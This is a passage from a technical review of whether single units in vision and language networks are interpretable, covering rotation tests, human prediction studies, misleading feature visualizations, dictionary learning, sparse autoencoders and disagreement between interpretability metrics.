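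In another test, they trained a weighted sum of all the units to predict each linguistic property, and checked how evenly the weights were spread. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer axes when the axes were the original units than when they were randomly rotated. Some units seem to carry more information about a property than others, without any one unit carrying all of it.

The study didn't test the hidden units of the MLP blocks, although there are stronger theoretical reasons to think those units are privileged. Its small effects therefore don't show how much a rotation would reduce the interpretability of those units.

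### Better than random is not the same as best

All these rotation tests compare the native axes with random ones, which are a weak baseline. Consider an idealised layer of 256 units that represents 256 features with directions at right angles. The units' activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the correlation between an axis and a feature equals the feature's weight on that axis. Ignoring signs, a feature spread evenly over k units has a weight of 1/√k on each of them. After a random rotation, the largest of its 256 weights is about 0.19 on average.

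| Units per feature | Best native axis | Best axis after a random rotation | Best possible axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

The native axes beat the random ones even when each feature is spread over 16 units. Each unit in that code also takes part in 16 features, so it is polysemantic. A rotation test would correctly find that the native axes are privileged, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that each unit carries one feature. The comparison with the best possible axis distinguishes the first row from the third.

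Agreement between networks doesn't solve the problem, because two networks that both learned this 16-unit code would match unit for unit. De Varda and colleagues treat "convergence" (the axis recurs in other systems) and "content" (the axis matches an interpretable property) as separate claims. They also note that a privileged axis need not be monosemantic (responding to only one feature).

The gap between the native axes and the best rotation depends on which properties the researchers chose, so it doesn't prove that the network uses a population code. Suppose a language model had one unit for each of many specific grammatical errors, such as a plural subject with a singular verb. The property "this sentence is grammatical" would depend on all of those units together. The best rotation could create a single axis that matches this property better than any native unit, even though the model's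 code was axis-aligned. Broden's labels can mislead in the same way if a network has separate units for several dog breeds and the list contains only "dog".

The gap seems to vary between kinds of network. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of vision networks and of the perceptual cortex come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. They suggest that a language model has to use the same activations for word forms, grammar, meaning and reasoning, which may force it to mix features more. They have not tested this explanation, and the difference could also come from their choice to study the residual stream, which has no ReLU.

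## What does it show when people fail to understand a unit?

If people can't predict how a unit responds, the unit may carry several unrelated features, as we would expect from a population code, or a single feature that people don't recognise. The images meant to explain the unit may also be unclear, or may show only its strongest responses. Or the participants may have been careless, or the task badly designed. These possibilities predict different results, so experiments can partly separate them.

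### Careless participants and flawed tasks

If careless participants cause the low scores, stricter selection should raise the scores, and no unit should be consistently harder than another. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel accepted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%. They then rejected people who missed more than one of five obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. After these and other checks, people still chose wrongly in about a fifth of the trials with exemplars.

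Participants' carelessness also can't explain why some units are much harder to understand than others. The same units tend to score as hard on Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automated measure, which involves no participants.

A badly designed task can hide the value of an explanation. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot study in which 42 people did the task with covered patches. One patch often covered only background, which made the answer obvious. People who saw no explanation were right 83% of the time, which left little room for a good explanation to help. For the main study, the researchers moved this patch onto another object or a different part of the same object.

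### Better pictures of the same units

If poor images cause the failures, better images should raise the scores for the same units. The output layer suits this test because training assigns each output unit a class, so researchers know what it should respond to. Fel and colleagues chose 19 classes, including peacocks, broccoli and hot dogs, and compared two ways of making feature visualizations.

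Any image is a sum of striped patterns, some coarse and some fine. The standard method, which Olah and co-workers introduced in 2017, adjusts the strength and position of each pattern. In large networks, it tends to fill the image with fine patterns that people can't interpret. The new method, MACO, fixes the strengths at their averages in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions, which matter more for recognising objects.

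The main study had 174 participants in four groups. One group saw standard visualizations, one saw MACO visualizations, one saw MACO visualizations with a mask that emphasised the most important areas, and one saw none. Each person completed 57 trials, one for each class in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Visualization | Odds of a right answer, compared with no visualization | Accuracy for someone who would otherwise score 60% |
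|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.3 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 2.0 times | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 2.5 times | 79% |

The last column illustrates what the odds mean. The units were the same in every group, so the weaker results with standard visualizations must come from the pictures. People can therefore fail to understand a unit even when it corresponds to a familiar class. But output units are unusually favourable cases, and a hidden unit may not correspond to anything so clear. People also found the vision transformer harder than the other two networks overall, so better pictures did not remove all the difficulty.

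Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared each hidden unit's score with natural exemplars to its score with feature visualizations. If difficulty depended only on the unit, the same units should be hard with both. The two scores were strongly correlated in some networks but not in others, which suggests that the type of explanation matters too. However, chance alone moves each unit's score by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points. Scores with visualizations were also closer to 50%, so they could differ less between units. Both effects would weaken the correlation even if the two kinds of image showed what each unit does equally well.

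### Visualizations that mislead

A visualization can also be clear but wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified GoogLeNet so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs but its visualization showed a donut.

They combined a feather unit F, a donut unit D and a small classifier E, whose output is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. If k is a very large number, the new unit A computes, in effect,

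A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

E is 1 for a photograph, so the first term is zero and A equals F, while for a synthetic image E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The visualization program feeds the network only synthetic images, so it produces a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole output layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

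They also altered a layer of ResNet-50 without using a classifier. Visualizations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added filters that are inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and dominate at higher levels. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Ordinary networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They fed visualizations of its output units back into the network and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their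 scores rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion may be too broad, because they tested one visualization method on the output units of one network. But if people fail to understand a unit from its visualizations, the result is a good reason not to attribute that failure to the unit. Natural exemplars avoid this problem because they are photographs, although Geirhos and colleagues note that someone with access to the network can manipulate those too.

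### What the impossibility theorem says

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether any visualization method based on extreme activations could be reliable. In their theorem, an observer knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and has to predict the activation for every other input. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most half the unit's range.

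The theorem shows that for any prediction rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error. A second theorem shows that the observer can't be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results apply to neural networks in general. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, for example that the activation changes slowly enough from one input to the next.

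A unit that computes a weighted sum of two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and compare

f = 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂ and g = 0.01x₁ + 0.99x₂.

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 when both inputs are 0 and their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1, so a perfect visualization would be the same for each. But when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, f is 0.99 and g is 0.01. If the inputs were two features, a unit that responded almost entirely to one would have the same visualization as a unit that responded almost entirely to the other.

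The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible units and inputs, while an experiment measures average success on real units, often with images close to the extremes. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that people will score 50%. Their 80% score with exemplars is consistent with it, and a low score wouldn't confirm it. Because the theorem applies whether a unit carries one feature or many, we can't use it to choose between the two codes.

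### Beyond the strongest responses

If people fail because they see only the images that activate a unit most strongly, they should do well on equally extreme images and worse on others. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found this when they used less extreme query images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network comes from its most strongly activating images. They set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They then ranked the images by the unit's activation and added up the changes, counting helpful and harmful ones alike.

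| Images included, strongest first | Average share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The unit's top 15 images have almost nine times the effect of 15 average images, but nearly all of its effect comes from all the other images. Someone who understands a unit's top images may therefore understand very little of what it does.

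Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing the whole range with a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

P(c₁|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c₁, such as "dog". The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The program chooses up to ten concepts for each unit, but stops earlier if another concept would improve the correlation with the real activations by 0.02 or less.

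In the last block of ResNet-50, unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. Unit 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, though the kind of bird varies with the level. Oikarinen and Weng call unit 140 mostly monosemantic. People could fail a test on images that activate either unit less strongly, but only unit 136 mixes unrelated features.

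On 10,000 images not used to fit the descriptions, the predicted activations for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones. This was about twice the correlation of the best earlier method, but it accounts for only 14% of the variation in activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a unit's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network's loss was preserved. The predictions scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation and 1 is perfect.

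### Asking people about the whole range

Many crowdsourced studies show people a written explanation of a unit along with the images that activate it most, and ask whether the two match. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this measures only the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept. If the top images all show huskies, then "husky", "dog" and "animal" all get a perfect score. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a test ignores weaker activations and doesn't check whether every image that fits the explanation activates the unit.

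*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the final version of the study, proposes measuring the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept across all images. Having people label 50,000 images for one explanation of one unit would cost about $600, so the study reduced the cost in two ways. It used SigLIP to pick out the images likely to matter most for the correlation, and weighted the results to correct for this selection. It also combined several people's answers, using an estimate of how often people make mistakes and SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. These changes reduced the cost of the whole study from about $90,000 to $2,160.

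The study covered 100 units from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late MLP layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five methods each produced an explanation for every unit, giving 1,000 unit-explanation pairs. For each pair, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which of 180 images contained the concept, with three workers judging each image.

The best of the five methods, the weighted sum limited here to one concept per unit, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one fitted to the whole range of activations. Two methods in which a language model writes the description did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to descriptions that fit too narrowly to the images that activate a unit most strongly. These comparisons support the idea that explanations based on those images miss much of what a unit does.

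Mistakes by the raters could account for some of the low scores. Their error rate was about 23%, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and a unit responds to that concept and nothing else. If three raters each independently made mistakes on 23% of images, their majority vote would have a correlation of only 0.21 with the unit. This calculation is pessimistic because people rarely confuse things that look very different, and the way Oikarinen and colleagues combined the answers reduces the problem further.

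Replacing the raters with SigLIP gives some idea of how much human error lowered the scores. With SigLIP and one concept per unit, the best method's correlation was 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B/16. With several concepts, Oikarinen and Weng had obtained 0.38 and 0.35. Human error and the limit of one concept therefore each seem to lower the score, but most of the variation remains unexplained even when both are removed. A related version of SigLIP helped choose the concepts, so shared mistakes could inflate these scores.

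Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes of the remaining failure: the units have no simple explanation, the explanations are not good enough, or the model that predicts activations from the explanations is not good enough. They believe much of the failure comes from the units, but their experiments don't separate the three causes. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make the same criticism of tests that begin with a one-sentence description. When predictions fail, it is hard to tell whether the description was poor or what it describes was hard to interpret.

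### A mixture, or one unfamiliar feature?

Even if careful observers fail to understand a unit after seeing good images from its whole activation range, the unit could still carry a single feature that people have never needed to notice.

In ResNet-50, the weighted sums used 4.7 concepts per unit on average. The improvement from adding concepts doesn't by itself show that a unit carries a mixture, because several familiar concepts can also approximate one unfamiliar feature. A unit that responds to a particular texture of spotted fur might be described as "leopard plus dalmatian plus cheetah", although it carries only one feature. Unit 136 is a more convincing mixture because snow and dogs look so different, though some dogs in the photographs may be standing in snow.

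If unfamiliar features were the main problem, we might expect networks that make decisions more like people's to have clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks on a benchmark of how closely their decisions agree with human ones, and found that the more human-like networks did not have higher interpretability scores. This is only weak evidence that unfamiliar features are not the main problem, because nine networks is a small sample and two systems can reach the same decisions using different features.

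The experiment also gave people little chance to learn an unfamiliar feature. Participants got feedback, but no one saw the same unit twice. A better test would give each person many trials on one unit. If the unit carries a single unfamiliar feature, people who learn to spot it in photographs of animals should also recognise it in photographs of buildings. If the unit mixes unrelated features, people would have to learn each one separately.

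### Might a better explanation make the units clear?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel accept that the networks may already be interpretable and that researchers just haven't found the right way to explain them. But they reply that they used the two best and most widely used methods available, and that neither showed any improvement in larger networks.

This answer supports their conclusion about scale better than it supports a claim about how understandable the units are. If both methods were poor, both could miss an improvement. MACO also strengthened the objection, since it made some units easier to predict than the standard visualizations did. It even helped with a vision transformer, a type of network for which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found no convincing visualization method.

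On the other hand, researchers could fail with any number of explanations, and someone could still object that a better one exists. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel cite a 2020 paper by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, for the principle that researchers should test hypotheses that could turn out false, as well as producing explanations that look convincing. The objection becomes testable only if its supporters name the explanation and say in advance how well people will predict particular units with it. Failure with two methods also doesn't show that no good explanation exists, because a third might work.

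Even if the units can't be explained one at a time, the network may still have understandable features spread over several units, as in the toy network that represented each feature with a pair of units. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) raises this concern about the study with 174 participants and suggests repeating it with meaningful directions in activation space instead of single units.

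The table sets out how to interpret different kinds of failure.

| What happens | What it supports | What it leaves open | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail even on units with a known, familiar class | A fault in the images, the task or the participants | Whether hidden units are understandable | Better images and more careful participants, plus a group that sees no explanation |
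| People fail with visualizations but succeed with exemplars | Poor or misleading visualizations | How many features the unit carries | Different visualizations of the same units |
| People succeed on the strongest images but fail on weaker ones | An explanation that covers too little of the unit's range | Whether the weaker images show another feature or a different form of the same one | Reference images from the whole range |
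| Careful people fail with good images from the whole range | A unit with no simple, familiar description | Whether it mixes features or carries one unfamiliar feature | Many trials on the same unit with feedback, then a test on new kinds of image |
| People fail on most units in a layer | Single units are a poor way to describe the layer | Whether the layer has understandable features in other directions | The same task with other directions from that layer |

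## Do people understand other directions better than single units?

If single units describe a layer poorly, other directions in its activation space might work better. Researchers can search for directions that fit the layer's activations, then ask people to predict how strongly images activate them. Random directions won't work better, since Zhou and colleagues found that random rotations removed most of a layer's concept detectors.

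### Learning a dictionary of directions

Dictionary learning describes each activation vector as a sum of a limited set of directions and works out those directions from the data. The directions are the dictionary's elements. Like Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla in their study of brain recordings, Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They recorded the activations of a layer's p units for n images in a table A, with one row per image, and looked for two smaller tables, Z and D, that minimise

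‖A − ZDᵀ‖, with no negative numbers in Z or D.

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so the method makes ZDᵀ as close to A as it can. Each of the k columns of D is a dictionary element, with one weight per unit. Each row of Z lists how strongly the k elements are present in one image.

Suppose a layer has three units. Feature A activates units 1 and 2 equally, and feature B activates units 2 and 3 equally.

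| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Unit 2 responds to both features. With k set to 2, NMF recovers the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), apart from their lengths, because any other pair that reproduces the table needs a negative number somewhere.

The method doesn't assume a population code. If every feature had its own unit, elements with a single non-zero weight could fit the data perfectly. But if k is smaller than the number of features, NMF has to merge some of them, and merging features that tend to occur together adds the least error.

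A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does a similar job. It computes the strength fᵢ of each element directly from the activations x, and then adds the elements dᵢ up again:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), x′ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), where the second term penalises using many elements at once. The autoencoder usually has many more elements than the layer has units, so it can describe superposition. Its elements can also have negative weights. Colin and colleagues preferred NMF because activations are never negative after a ReLU, so an element with negative weights may point in a direction that no activation can have. They also consider NMF less sensitive to training settings.

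### Dictionary elements against units

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people online for three experiments and analysed the responses of the 392 who passed their checks. Each person did 40 trials of the standard task. One group saw only images chosen for single units, and the other saw only images chosen for dictionary elements.

The researchers used 80 units from each of two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten elements from the whole layer's activations on those images. They compared the unit with the element that was most often the strongest of the ten.

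| Experiment | Network | Single units | Dictionary elements | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| II, with category control | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| III, with category control | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the gain is statistically significant in all three experiments. The control in experiments II and III makes it harder to solve a trial from the category of the images alone. The gain in ResNet50 was larger with the control than without it, so the category shortcut probably doesn't explain the gain.

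If people either know the answer or guess, the share of trials in which they knew it rose from 58% for single units to 67% for dictionary elements in experiment I, from 52% to 70% in experiment II and from 54% to 63% in experiment III. Scores from different experiments are harder to compare. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had measured about 83% correct answers for single units of ResNet50, almost the same as for the dictionary elements in experiment I.

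Dictionary elements from later layers were easier to understand. The correlation between depth and score was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For single units the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth. That is plausible, but finding a significant correlation for dictionary elements and a non-significant one for single units doesn't establish that the two correlations differ. With about 80 units per network, chance alone would produce a gap as large as VGG16's roughly one time in three.

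### How far the elements are from single units

To measure how close the dictionary elements come to single units, Colin and colleagues used their index of axis alignment, which runs from 0 (equal weights on all units) to 1 (a single unit). For an element d in a layer of p units, the index is

(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If m units share the weight equally, the ratio ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂ is √m.

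The average index was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, an element with equal weights on 100 units scores 0.40, and one with equal weights on 86 units scores 0.45. Real elements have unequal weights, so a few units may contribute much more than the rest. If the weights were the absolute values of random draws from a bell curve, the index would be about 0.22. The elements are therefore more concentrated than random directions but much less concentrated than single units. The index also depends on layer width, so equal weights on 100 units would score 0.80 in a layer of 2,048 units.

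The comparison between the two networks depended on whether people saw dictionary elements or single units. People did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with dictionary elements (85.1% against 81.5%), but there was no significant difference with single units. VGG16 had also scored slightly higher than ResNet50 on the automated measure of Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (89.3% against 87.4%). These results support Colin and colleagues' warning against comparing networks by their units alone.

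In the March 2026 version of their study, Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater superposition in ResNet50. The published abstract describes the lower alignment only as "consistent with more distributed and potentially more superposed representations". The weaker wording is justified because a feature can be spread over many units without superposition. In the rotated two-unit example, two features share two units, but their directions are still at right angles. A dictionary of ten elements also can't show that a layer has more features than units.

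### What a gain of 4 to 9 points says about the code

In the experiments, people recognised some directions outside the native basis more easily than they recognised single units. This counts against the view that single units are the clearest description of these layers, but it is weaker evidence against an axis-aligned code, which could produce the same result.

Suppose a layer has three units, one that responds only to scales, one only to fins and one only to water. The scales unit responds equally to fish and snakes, and the water unit to fish and boats. If most of the 300 images show fish, NMF may merge the three units into one element, which is highest for fish. People will find it easier to match two images of fish than to notice that fish and snakes both have scales. The element would then score higher than any of the three units, even though each unit carries exactly one feature.

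The way the researchers chose the elements may also have increased the gain. They chose the element for the pattern that dominates a unit's strongest images. They rejected a random choice, which might have picked an element that captured only noise, and a choice by importance to the network's decisions, which would have favoured the dictionaries. If half of a unit's strongest images show dogs and the others show bridges or striped cloth, their rule probably picks the dog element. People are then tested on dogs alone, so the test doesn't show whether the dictionary has clear elements for bridges and cloth. Some of the 300 images used to learn an element could also reappear in its trials, so the test doesn't fully separate learning the direction from judging it.

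The size of the gain also doesn't measure how distributed the code is. An idealised observer, who needs only one matching reference among nine, would score 76% on a unit with about 13 unrelated features and 85% on an element with about eight. An element could therefore be clearer than a unit and still mix several features. Ten elements learned from 300 images may also be a poor estimate of the layer's real features, and if so, better directions would show a larger gain.

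The average also doesn't show which units gained. If people already scored 100% on 60% of the units and guessed at 50% on the rest, a rise in the average from 80% to 85% would mean a rise from 50% to 62.5% on the unclear units. Each element was chosen to go with a particular unit, so one could check whether the gains are concentrated on units that show several unrelated things, though in the fish example they need not be.

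To check whether the elements matter to the network as much as the units do, Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive its class scores are to small changes in each. They found no significant difference in ResNet50 and slightly greater sensitivity to the elements in VGG16. This makes it less likely that the elements are clear to people but irrelevant to the network, although estimating sensitivity is not the same as changing the activations and observing the result.

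The study covers only two convolutional networks, and Colin and colleagues note that it does not test dictionaries learned from a layer's activations on a full dataset.

### Principal components in AlexNet

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared units with principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Each later component is the direction along which they vary most among those at right angles to all earlier components.

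The researchers illustrated a series of points along each direction, from low to high, using the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. Twenty-two participants saw each series both in order and shuffled, and were asked to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components than with units in every layer of AlexNet. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

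This task has the advantage of covering a direction's whole range, not just its extremes, but the way the researchers chose the images may have put units at a disadvantage. Moving along one unit in the first fully connected layer, fc1, changes only one of 4,096 coordinates. Which images are closest depends mostly on the other coordinates, so the images may hardly change from one end of the series to the other. People would then struggle to see the order even if the unit carried a single clear feature. Moving along a leading principal component changes many coordinates together, the way they vary across real images.

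Dey and colleagues also argue that principal components give a more complete explanation. In fc1, the first 42 components account for 80% of the variance in the activations, while reaching the same share with single units takes the 2,782 with the highest variance.

The units could not have done better than the principal components in this comparison, because by definition no 42 directions at right angles to each other capture more variance than the first 42 principal components. The gap can be large even when the code is perfectly axis-aligned. Suppose 100 units each carry one feature, all with the same variance, and every pair of features has a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 99 × 0.8)/100 = 80% of the variance, and it takes 80 units to reach the same share. But that component is the average of all the features, so studying it would not reveal what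 any one of them is.

The variance along a direction may also have little to do with whether the network uses it. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that principal components give the most complete explanation of a network's outputs only under very strict assumptions. In general, reconstructing a layer accurately doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because later layers may depend on a direction with low variance and be unaffected by one with high variance.

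Dey and colleagues' other measure of completeness avoids part of this problem. They removed directions one by one and recorded how much accuracy on ImageNet fell. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the components with the most variance did more damage than removing the units with the most variance, so the leading components matter to the network. But each component also contains far more of the layer's activity than a single unit does, so a fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance.

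The choice of method also matters, because a method can reproduce a layer's activations and still miss the properties that generated them. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built a bank of 28 edge filters that differed in three known properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis missed the angle, and NMF recovered none of the three. The researchers judged this by looking at synthetic images, and smoothly varying properties such as angle are hard for NMF because it builds everything from non-negative parts.

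### Directions from groups of similar images

Klindt and colleagues found directions with a simpler method, K-means, which sorts images into groups with similar activation patterns. The centre of each group gives a direction. They applied this to 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored units and directions with their interpretability index, which measures how similar to one another the five images are that activate a unit or direction most strongly.

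The K-means directions scored higher than the units with 128, 256 and 512 groups. They also beat principal components, independent components, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. The directions also did better than the units in an automated version of the prediction task, including on images with less extreme activations.

We would expect a method that groups images by similarity to score highly, but a group is not the same as a feature. A photograph of a red car on grass falls into one group, although it may contain separate features for red, car and grass. Klindt and colleagues also found that the K-means directions scored higher than the units in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage comes from the images, the architecture or the method rather than from a code the network learned.

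They then looked for clear directions that involve only two units. For every pair of units a and b in the layer, they added the two activations, after putting them on the same scale, and calculated

synergy = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)],

where II is the interpretability index. Most pairings made things worse, but a sizeable share were clearer than either unit alone. Units that were already clear had less to gain from a partner.

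We would see this if some features were split between two units. We would also see some of it by chance, because a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs, each unit has 255 possible partners, and the index is based on only five images. Testing the best pairs on new images would show how many are real.

Klindt and colleagues found similar results in brain recordings. One macaque dataset covered 449 recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex and 1,379 images, and another covered 159 neurons in a face-selective area. K-means directions were more predictable than single neurons in both. In functional MRI recordings from eight people, the directions were more predictable than single voxels and matched better between people and between recording sessions.

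The researchers who collected the second macaque dataset had concluded that individual neurons carry separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues found that the directions matched such properties even better. However, a direction combines many noisy recordings, which averages out some of the noise. It would therefore be more stable than a single neuron even if many neurons each carried the same single feature.

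### Ratings of dictionary elements in language models

The first well-known comparison in language models favoured dictionaries by a much wider margin. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 units. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 elements on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors.

One researcher then rated units and elements without knowing which was which. For each one, the rater saw text from across its whole activation range, divided into intervals, and scored how clear, consistent and specific the best explanation was. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 units and elements. The median score was 12 for elements and 0 for units, where 0 meant the rater could not guess what the unit represented. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

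Some elements had no counterpart among the units. One responded to Hebrew text, but its most correlated unit had a correlation of only 0.1, and the researchers found no unit whose top examples featured Hebrew. Another element from the same sparse autoencoder responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Its closest unit had a correlation of 0.18 and also responded to code, web addresses and other things. These cases are better evidence for a population code than the average rating, because they identify features that no single unit carries.

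The study used a very small model and a single rater, who was also one of its authors. The researchers left out 460 of the 4,096 elements, which responded to almost nothing or nothing. The number of features also depended on the dictionary's size. There was one feature for base64 with 512 elements, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. Bricken and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries split broad features into finer ones, which would mean that no single dictionary gives a definitive list of the network's features.

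Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and finds that differences in their design, aims and test conditions make it hard to say how well the method works. The autoencoders' advantage over units is also less clear than it was. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP units give as sparse a description of a model's computations as autoencoder elements do.

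### Can the scores tell a trained network from a random one?

If high scores show that a dictionary has found what a network learned, the scores should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each element from examples and used the description to judge whether marked words in new text activated the element.

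In many settings, especially with larger models, elements from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were close to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with new noise every time the word appeared.

A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so a dictionary can find elements that respond to a single word and are easy to describe. Training does change what dictionaries find, but the usual scores can miss the difference. Heap and colleagues detected it by measuring how many different words activate each element. In the trained models, elements in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and similarly found many single-word elements and few others that made sense.

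Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that produced them.

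They also trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting some parts to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. But one of the restrictions was fairly loose. It kept each direction within about 37 degrees of its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions.

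Average scores count every element equally, so they can hide another problem with the elements that account for the most activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that these elements tend to be harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. Out of thousands of elements, the ten most frequently active typically supplied about 8% of the total activation for an input.

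### Disagreement between the metrics for images

Dictionaries for image networks have the same difficulty. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven quality measures across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. Some measures describe the dictionary itself, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations and how similar its elements are to each other.

Two of the measures are meant to capture interpretability more directly. The first, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), resembles Klindt and colleagues' index. It averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to those that activate the element strongly. For the second, a program captions small patches of each image, and a language model uses the captions to describe the element and then predict its activation on other patches.

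These two measures did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with any of the rest. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures correlated strongly, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts. Every autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for at least 89% of the variance in its activations, but the average prediction score never exceeded 0.43.

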